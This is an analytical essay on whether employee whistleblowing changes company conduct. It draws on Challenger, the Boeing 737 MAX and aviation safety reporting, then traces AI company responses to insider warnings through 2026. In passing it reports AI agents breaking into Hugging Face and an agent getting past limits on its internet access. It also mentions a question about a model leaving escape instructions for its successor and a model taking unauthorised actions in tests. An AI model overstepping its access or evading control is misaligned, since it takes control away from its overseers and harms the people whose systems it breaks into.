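*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, a preliminary draft by Heese and Leonelli (2025), suggests that people report more when they see a regulator act. OSHA issued press releases about safety violations only when the penalty was above a threshold, so the researchers could compare 554 publicised cases with cases below it. After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 per cent, and inspections by about 14 per cent. The effect appeared only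 when the news media covered the release, and it lasted about six months. The draft also reports fewer injuries, but its figures for the size of that effect are inconsistent.

This fits the old survey of federal employees, most of whom wanted to know that a report would do some good.

### The cases nobody sees

Nearly all this research is limited to wrongdoing that came to light. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) tried to estimate how much stays hidden. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following the Enron scandal, its former clients came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have gone undetected. By comparing these companies with others, they estimate that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

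The missing cases could bias the results in either direction. Employees who kept quiet probably expected worse treatment than those who spoke up, so the results may understate the harm that whistleblowers risk. But when a manager hears a concern and quickly fixes the problem, there is no lawsuit or news story to count, so whistleblowing looks less useful than it is.

Accounting also has written standards. An investigator can compare a company's reported revenue with its invoices and often tell which is wrong. The three safety cases that follow are closer to AI because people gave warnings, or could have, before the disaster happened.

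### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In cold weather, rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known about the danger for months. Roger Boisjoly warned the company's vice-president of engineering in July 1985 that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but the team struggled to get resources. NASA also knew about damaged seals. It had made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar for one flight after another.

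On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended in a conference call that NASA wait until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, and one told the vice-president of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers withdrew the recommendation. The senior NASA officials who could have postponed the launch never heard about the argument.

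The engineers had better evidence than they showed. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, one of which had launched at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at every flight and found that all four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. The engineers might have been harder to overrule if their charts had included every flight.

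Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had refused to sign the approval to launch, told the commission what had happened. Thiokol moved both men away from their usual work, and members of Congress protested. NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint, which never caused another accident. The disclosures after Challenger were much less effective at changing how NASA's managers responded to engineers' concerns. In 2003, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of possible damage to the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way home.

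### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Several Boeing employees had seen signs of trouble. In 2012 a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and he considered the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set it off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to approve the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing staff to do some of its checks. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that four of those staff knew about the simulator test and that none told the FAA.

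In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off", and urged him to stop production because overworked staff were making mistakes. Boeing kept the production line running. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to the board. Investigators did not trace the crashes to the problems he described, so it is unclear whether acting on his warnings would have prevented either one.

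The employees had not stopped the aircraft from flying, but regulators around the world grounded it after the second crash. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing's internal messages then became important evidence, including one in which a pilot wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA, though a jury later acquitted the pilot. Congress also extended aviation's whistleblower protections to people who work for aircraft manufacturers.

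In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Boeing said that reports to its internal safety channel then rose by more than 500 per cent. The channel had existed for years, so many employees had presumably noticed problems earlier and not reported them.

### Confidential reporting in American aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the pilots at TWA.

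The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, gives pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew a way to warn the whole industry. NASA runs it because aviation staff were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then alerts the FAA, airlines or manufacturers to hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person sends NASA a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

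NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. Many are not whistleblowing in the usual sense, because people mostly describe their own mistakes or hazards that nobody was hiding. Nobody can isolate how much the reports have contributed to making flying far safer since the system began in 1976, because better aircraft, training and instruments also helped. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. The system works because the FAA and the airlines can act on the information it sends them and usually want to.

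### When disclosure changes conduct

Five conditions recur in these cases and studies. Researchers have tested protection and rewards fairly well, but the others are judgements based on a few cases.

| Condition | Challenger | 737 MAX | Aviation reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken rule | Weak: NASA had waived its own bar to launching | Yes: Boeing misled the FAA | Often, by the person reporting |
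| Documents | Memos and flight data | Test results and messages | Written reports |
| An authority able to act | Yes, but it did not hear in time | Yes, but it did not hear in time | Yes |
| Protection or reward | Little | Little before 2020 | Strong protection, no reward |
| Time before the harm | Six months after Boisjoly's memo | Almost three years after the engineer's question | Usually, because most reports concern near misses |

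Broken rules are becoming easier to identify at frontier AI companies because California now requires the largest ones to follow their own safety frameworks. But the companies write those frameworks themselves, while an accountant who reports fraud relies on standards set outside the company. An AI company can rewrite its framework, much as NASA waived its own restriction on launching, and an employee who objects then has only an opinion that the change was unwise.

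AI companies have plenty of documents, because their staff write constantly in chat channels and their systems leave logs. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident could even read what the agents wrote to one another. But this evidence can be harder to interpret than evidence in other industries. When Thiokol's engineers assessed the O-rings, they had about two dozen launches to plot against temperature, while nobody has that many examples of AI that may be able to escape human control. AI documents can also be dangerous to disclose. A test report that shows how a model builds a weapon or breaks into a network might help someone else do the same, whereas an invoice that proves fraud doesn't help anyone else commit it.

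No American agency approves AI models before release the way the FAA approves aircraft. A regulator that received a convincing warning about a model could investigate or seek a penalty, but could not block the release by withholding approval. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or withdraw it from the market there, but a company in California could keep training it and using it internally. Boeing's case shows that authority isn't enough if the regulator depends on the company's staff for information. An AI regulator would probably depend on company staff even more, because so few people outside the companies understand the systems.

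Some AI staff have protection, but none of it is as simple as the FAA's ten-day rule. An AI researcher who accidentally gives an agent internet access cannot report the mistake to an outside body in exchange for a waived penalty. A version of that rule for AI would be cheap, and it would suit problems that companies share. If one company's agents found a way out of a common kind of test environment, its rivals could check their own environments before the same thing happened to them. Companies would worry about revealing methods to competitors, which is much less often a problem for airlines, so the body running the system would have to remove technical secrets as well as names.

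Rewards are less promising. The False Claims Act could apply if an AI company lied to the government about a model the government was buying, but not to a danger that cost the government nothing. Rewards calculated from fines are also paid only after a regulator has found a violation. Whistleblowers in three settled cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, which are large sums even for an AI researcher, but such cases took years to finish.

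Having enough time is the condition most likely to fail. At NASA and Boeing the warnings came early enough, but the organisations changed only after people had died. Aviation could learn this way because each crash killed a limited number of people, and the industry survived to find the cause and fix the other aircraft. The Hugging Face incident gave AI companies a similar chance to learn, with little harm done. If some AI failures are as large as the insiders fear, a company may not get another chance.

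## What AI companies did after insiders warned

Frontier AI companies have changed course many times since 2024, often within days of a warning from their own staff. That timing proves less than it seems to. In the autumn of 2026 insiders spoke out so often that almost anything a company did came soon after some warning. Six questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. Did the change come soon after the warning, or had the company already begun it?
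2. Was it what the insiders had asked for?
3. Did the company give the warning as its reason?
4. Did the change cost the company anything?
5. Did it last?
6. What else could explain it?

A company's stated reason for a concession is probably the least reliable guide to why it acted, since executives rarely like to admit that staff pressure moved them. The money or time it gave up is a better guide, because a company seldom gives up either unless something has worried it. It may make a concession that requires neither just to end a week of bad press.

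### OpenAI gives up its exit terms

The clearest success came in May 2024, when OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the agreement was mutual. It did so within five days of Kelsey Piper's first article on its exit agreements. This gave the critics most of what they wanted, and it seems to have lasted.

OpenAI said its staff had noticed the problem about a month before the article, roughly when Daniel Kokotajlo was refusing to sign. Even if the company's account is right, an employee may have prompted the change.

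The change also required little of OpenAI. The company lost some power over its critics, but it could make the change with a memo, and no rival gained from it. The complaint was about contracts, which a reporter could publish with the executives' signatures on them. Warnings about AI itself are rarely as easy to prove, and acting on them usually requires a company to give up more.

### A committee in place of a team

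Jan Leike publicly criticized OpenAI on the day of Piper's article, saying it should put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparation for more capable models. Eleven days later, the company announced a Safety and Security Committee, including Altman, to advise its board. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model.

OpenAI did not revive the Superalignment team. When five US senators asked that summer about the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised the team, Altman replied that OpenAI would devote at least that share to safety work across the whole company. This new promise was easier to keep and harder to check, because OpenAI could count anything it classed as safety work.

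In September 2024, Altman left the committee and the board gave it power to delay a launch. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. These changes improved oversight and have lasted, but Leike had complained about resources and priorities, which a committee does not supply. The senators' questions may have contributed as much to the changes as the resignations did.

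### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have kept a stake in it but lost control.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control of the company to recruit people like them. Later that month, former staff, academics and others urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware in an open letter to stop OpenAI's plan to end that control. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

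OpenAI met the campaigners' main demand within a month. It said it had decided after listening to civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. It is very believable that the attorneys general influenced the decision, because they, unlike the former employees, could have gone to court to block the restructuring. Musk's lawsuit and a coalition of Californian charities were also putting pressure on the company. The former employees probably mattered most as witnesses to what OpenAI had told its recruits, which outsiders didn't know.

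The terms agreed in October 2025 gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 per cent. The attorneys general obtained commitments that the safety committee could halt a release, and that directors would put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security questions. But the old limit on investors' profits, which many of the campaigners had wanted to keep, was removed. The terms are still among the few changes on this list that a government official can hold OpenAI to.

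### The revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's staff had already shown that they could force the company to change a decision much faster than any regulator could. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By 20 November, 738 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Within about two days, Altman had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

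The staff revolt easily passes most of the test. Employees got nearly everything they asked for, almost at once, and Altman still runs the company. But they had powerful allies in Microsoft and other investors, who also wanted Altman back. The dismissal had also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The board barely explained why it dismissed the chief executive, and a law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, so it would be unfair to call the staff revolt a vote against safety. But the revolt, the largest known use of staff power at a frontier AI company, strengthened an executive whom insiders later criticised. It removed directors who had been willing to overrule him, and some people who knew the Superalignment team's work thought the team lost its influence afterwards.

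It is also weak evidence of what staff could achieve by asking for caution. About 96 per cent of them made the same threat, they had jobs waiting for them, and their demand protected the value of their shares. A demand to slow down would probably divide them and might cost them money.

### The resignations of February 2026

Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising in ChatGPT had no visible effect. OpenAI began testing adverts in the week she resigned. Mrinank Sharma had not asked Anthropic for anything specific, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success, but later in the month he left, the company still dropped its commitment to pause dangerous training.

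The exception is OpenAI's "adult mode", which the company shelved about two months after dismissing Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed it, though many others had too. Dropping the plan was also easier than giving up a new frontier model would be, because it didn't put OpenAI behind in the race.

### What had already changed before Coxon resigned

When Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, OpenAI had been talking about a slower pace of AI development for weeks. CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development* reports that the company said in July that the world would at some point "need to pace the rate of AI advancement". According to Bloomberg, Altman said that month that he had raised the same need with White House officials.

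The break-in at Hugging Face had also drawn in Congress, which did not need Coxon to learn that something had gone wrong. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 10 August, described a list of questions from House Democrats, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the next day, reported 51 signatures on two letters to the companies. The letters also called for hearings.

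OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, about three weeks after more than 1,000 AI staff petitioned for a way to slow development. CNA links the pause to the break-in, while Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training partly in response to growing concern, including the petition. The break-in looks like the main cause, because OpenAI used the time to strengthen its defences against another one. The petition may have made the decision easier to defend inside the company.

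The pause was also short. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, but told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

Three days after that release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Coxon resigned two days later. He used harsher language and reached a far larger audience, but Pachocki had already made part of the same argument.

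### The week after Coxon resigned

Coxon's clearest effect was on other insiders. The Irish Times reports that he prompted AI workers to speak publicly, which Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation, called "a bit of a dam break". Coxon's colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him publicly. Within days, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for AI companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would "kill us all".

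An effect on executives is harder to trace. Altman told a company-wide meeting that week that OpenAI could slow down, perhaps together with other companies, though some might not agree. He did not commit OpenAI to anything at the meeting. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) calls this a notable change, because in 2023 he had publicly rejected an open letter asking for a pause, but it also reports that his tone had been shifting for months. Coxon may have affected when Altman said this to the whole staff more than whether he believed it.

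On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. It had probably prepared the policy already, since one day is little time to develop one. The same day, California's governor signed a law setting rules for independent auditors of AI products. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive announced the company's support for the bill at about the time the governor's office said he had signed it. OpenAI gave up nothing by supporting the bill at that stage. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of having worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

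Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. It asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. Many of Amodei's own researchers agreed with Coxon at least in part, but Amodei gave other reasons for the essay. CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) cites two: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

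Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk replied, "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back the results. Holding back results is a much smaller concession than the pause in development some staff were asking for.

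### Share sales and lawsuits

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to look responsible and to keep releasing products. Altman told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Nolan had reported three days earlier that the listing was already slipping towards 2027, so safety may have been only one of the causes. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

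David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, attributed the calls to slow down partly to self-interest. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he told the companies to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, since they would face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, a point that is hard to rebut where a company could act alone. The liability argument does not count against the insiders, because a company that fears lawsuits has more reason to listen to an employee who knows where the danger is.

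### The promise to let evaluators in

Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators access is a good test of how well such pledges last, because people can check whether Anthropic keeps it. Anthropic made the commitment without waiting for anyone else, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, took it to be permanent. Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same.

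Amodei explains such quick imitation in his November essay. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take an interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff gives employees some influence even when they never complain. That influence is strongest over practices that other companies can copy without falling behind.

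The details took longer. In October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three levels of access:

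- At the first, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started here by reviewing one part of a risk report.
- At the second, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove specified material, and they can dispute the removals in public.
- At the third, METR has access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those at the second.

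METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, and Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it has not been fully met in practice, because full access is expensive and exposes intellectual property. That seems fair, though bringing in six outsiders whose findings Anthropic cannot veto goes further than anything the company did after earlier warnings.

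OpenAI has a weaker record. Its disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, came less than three weeks after Altman's pledge.

The evaluators fall well short of what many insiders wanted. They resemble the independent recipient for concerns that *A Right to Warn* called for in 2024, but they do not slow AI development. CNA says the companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely "without slowing its development", whereas some staff had urged their executives to pause.

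### Pauses, a shelved model and new launches

OpenAI paused again in late September, on a larger scale, after an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access. The company said it would stop most training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do.

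Giving up a finished flagship model is expensive, so this was a serious decision. But a failed test explains it better than Coxon's post does. Employees presumably ran that test and reported the result, which would make the decision an example of staff influence through ordinary work. The public hears least about this kind of influence, and it may be the most important.

Meanwhile the companies kept launching other models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. Anthropic had presumably trained most of Opus 5.5 before the essay, so the release does not strictly contradict it. But nobody outside the company can say whether, or by how much, the call for restraint delayed the release.

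Amodei has also rejected the demand some of his employees were making. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not get ahead and that AI can be built safely. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause if every relevant country joined it.

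Staff are more likely to have influenced Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models, announced on 30 November. The pause came six days after Madison Mills's report on unreleased models, and it will cost Anthropic sales. But Anthropic had told Mills that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, so it may have been considering the pause before her article appeared.

### Pachocki's common limits

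On 22 November Pachocki published the proposal that comes closest to what the petitioners wanted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants developers to agree on limits they would not cross until researchers reach a set milestone in monitoring and understanding AI. He thinks AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. A company could promise not to train a model whose perplexity on an agreed set of texts is below a certain figure.

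Perplexity is a practical measure because a company can calculate it during training, long before a launch, and rivals can compare results. But companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would first have to agree on a common unit. Perplexity would also miss some important progress. Mills names reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, as one of the techniques behind recent gains. It can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Pachocki allows for this by also proposing "other measurements."

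Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he linked it to the White House Accord of September, in which the companies agreed to develop safety standards. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date, so the endorsement has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up. Pachocki is an insider who has warned the public, but he also has more power than almost anyone to change what OpenAI trains, so this is not simply a case of a company answering its critics.

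### The political response

President Trump rejected the warnings almost at once. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted three dismissals in three days. Trump called the fears a hoax and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that he said pleased only China. He also asked why company leaders would want rules that might hurt their own businesses (*‘A sick conspiracy’*, The Indian Express, 2026). Vice President JD Vance was suspicious too, saying that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

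Their suspicion has some basis, since large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. But the administration's main argument was about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. Yet on 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord with six technology companies and described it as "morally binding".

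Congress was more receptive. The Korea Times judged the reaction to Coxon, which included Republicans such as Ted Cruz, broader than the reaction to earlier staff warnings. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* lists proposals from the following day for a new federal regulator, a special session of Congress and urgent talks with China. It also quotes a policy adviser who said that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before, although William Saunders had told a Senate subcommittee much the same thing in 2024, before AI agents had broken into a real company.

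The formal inquiries focused on that break-in. Senator Josh Hawley told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating it, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask for information. Ten House members from both parties then asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that their letter cited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and objected to relying on companies to decide which incidents to report. The House was about to leave for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the last day of votes. By late November, none of the proposals had become law.

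Some lawmakers wanted to hear from the employees. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited AI whistleblowers to a hearing on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* reports that Coxon agreed to testify, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned them they could be subpoenaed. Menin had also proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any penalties the city recovered from AI companies. After Mills's report in November, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK. Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year.

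Coxon probably deserves credit for much of this attention, because the agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier and drawn far less. He gave lawmakers a reason to investigate the incident that week.

### The test applied

In the table, "how soon" counts from the most relevant warning or staff demand.

| Change | How soon | What insiders wanted? | Company's reason | Cost to company | Lasted? | Other explanations |
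|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman reinstated (2023) | About two days | Yes | Agreement with the board | Lost directors willing to overrule him | Yes | Microsoft and other investors |
| OpenAI drops exit terms (2024) | Five days | Mostly | Admitted a mistake | Low | Apparently | It may have begun the change earlier |
| OpenAI's safety committee (2024) | 11 days | In part | Need for safety advice | Low | Yes, and it grew stronger | Senators' questions |
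| Nonprofit keeps control of OpenAI (2025) | Under a month | Mostly | Talks with officials and civic leaders | Moderate | Yes | Attorneys general, Musk's lawsuit |
| "Adult mode" shelved (2026) | About two months | Yes | Unclear | Moderate | Apparently | Investors and advisers |
| OpenAI's August training pause (2026) | About three weeks | In part | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks of some training | No | The break-in |
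| Evaluators at Anthropic (2026) | Four days to the pledge | In part | AI building AI, and the break-in | Moderate | Yes, with limits | Pressure for audits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (2026) | About three weeks | In part | Failed internal tests | High | Unclear | The tests themselves |
| Common limits proposed (2026) | About four months | Mostly | AI may soon speed up its own progress | None yet | Not in force | Pachocki's own views |
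| Anthropic's release pause (2026) | Six days | In part | Safety work must keep up | High | Too early to tell | It may have planned the pause already |

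## Whether employees can slow a race between companies

Insiders have won changes at individual companies, but no group of companies has yet agreed to slow down together. Slowing the race is harder than catching an employer that breaks its own rules. One person with a document can expose a company that skipped a required test. But if all the companies have the same reason to hurry and do so without breaking their rules, an insider may have nothing to expose.

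### How likely someone is to speak

*A Right to Warn*, as quoted by VentureBeat, calls current and former employees "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". A simple calculation gives this some support. Suppose n employees know of a danger, and each reports it with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that all stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 per cent, the chance of a report is 64 per cent with 20 employees and 92 per cent with 50. A company would therefore struggle to keep a secret that many employees know, even if nearly all of them are too frightened to talk.

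Secrecy between teams makes n smaller. If the company lets only 5 of the 50 see the relevant results, the chance of a report falls to 23 per cent. Companies also separate teams to keep out spies and thieves, so outsiders can't treat separation as a sign that a company is hiding something.

Fear lowers p, each employee's chance of reporting, and tends to affect everyone at once. Suppose each of the 50 employees has a 9 per cent chance of reporting in a calm year, but only a 1 per cent chance after a well-publicised dismissal. If calm and frightened years are equally common, p still averages 5 per cent. But the chance of at least one report is 99 per cent in a calm year and 39 per cent in a frightened one. That averages 69 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if p were 5 per cent every year.

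Employees have some reason to fear being identified as whistleblowers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, on the theory that someone agonising over a leak rereads it. It also calls it a classic mistake to complain internally before blowing the whistle, because the company can easily connect the two. Yet company policies and some whistleblower laws expect employees to complain internally first.

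Employees may also leave the reporting to someone else, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each employee would gain twice as much from the danger being reported as they would lose by reporting it themselves. They would then do equally well by reporting or waiting if there were a 50 per cent chance that nobody else would report. If all employees are in this position and equally likely to report, the chance of at least one report is 75 per cent with two employees, but only 51 per cent with 50. Real people don't calculate like this, but the example is a good reason to make reporting somebody's job instead of hoping that one of many employees will volunteer.

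Automation could remove many of the witnesses. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that models were doing more of the work every month, including the design of experiments. If five people supervise agents that do the work of fifty, the chance of a report again falls to 23 per cent unless the agents raise the alarm. None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did so. Employees may also have less bargaining power in a shrinking company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reports that Meta planned to lay off more than 15,000 people, about a fifth of its staff, though it describes the wider trend of AI layoffs as contested.

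A report may achieve nothing, because it may not reach someone who understands it and acts. If 50 people each have a 5 per cent chance of reporting, and only half of all reports reach such a person, the chance of at least one useful report is 72 per cent. OpenAI had this problem before the Hugging Face break-in, when one team had seen the agents' message board but the leaders who needed to know about it had not seen it.

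### What a warning does to the race

Whether a warning slows a race depends on how it affects each competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading company chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity of the company behind. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

| Effect of the warning | Δ | e | s | Chance of disaster |
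|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Slows only the leader | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Slows both companies alike | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Slows only the company behind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Halves enmity | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| Slows the leader and halves enmity | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

The second row shows that whistleblowing at the leading company can make the race more dangerous. If the leader loses staff or training time because of a disclosure, and its rival carries on, the leader has to take more risks to stay ahead. The same disclosure at the second company would make everyone safer, unless a third company were close behind and became the new challenger.

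A warning can change the enmity in the table (e) without slowing any company. Suppose the trailing company values its own victory at 10, the leader's victory at 5 and a disaster at 0. Losing to the leader is then 5 points worse than winning, on a range of 10, so e = 0.5. If a researcher persuades the trailing company that a disaster would be much worse, at −10, the difference is still 5 but the range is now 20, so e = 0.25. The trailing company then has less reason to gamble, so the leader can take more precautions.

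An employee's warning can slow the race only if the trailing company believes it. A memo that frightens only the leading company's staff doesn't change the trailing company's view. Jacob Coxon's posts reached researchers at all the main companies, an advantage that even a well-argued internal memo lacks.

A warning can also raise enmity. Fortune quotes Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would act as responsibly. Evidence that one company is careless may strengthen that belief at its rivals. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75 while the lead stayed at 0.3, s would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Insiders therefore have a reason to describe problems that several companies share when they can do so honestly, though this doesn't justify keeping quiet about a problem at only one company.

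The discouraging second row depends on several assumptions, and a company that slows down alone can still reduce the danger if one of them fails:

- The leader may have some lead to spare. If it thinks its lead is 0.15 when it is really 0.3, it will choose s = 0.3. A warning could persuade it to double its precautions, and it would still win.
- The danger may come before the finishing line. A company that stops training a model that is breaking into other people's computers prevents harm immediately, whoever wins the race later.
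- Rivals may copy caution. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had, so restraint may spread too.
- A small lead may not decide the race. A company then gives up little by pausing for a month.

The main reason for companies to slow down together is to give researchers time to develop precautions that slow the work less. The model leaves this out, so in the third row a slowdown that affects everyone equally changes nothing. If researchers halved the speed lost to each precaution, a company with the same lead could achieve twice as much safety. With Δ at 0.1 and e initially at 0.5, s would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

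### Whether to stay or leave

Coxon's resignation got far more attention than anything he had done as an employee, but it removed a worried person from Anthropic. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this trade-off in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor even though customers could send goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about quality switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. It could manage without their money because the state paid for its losses.

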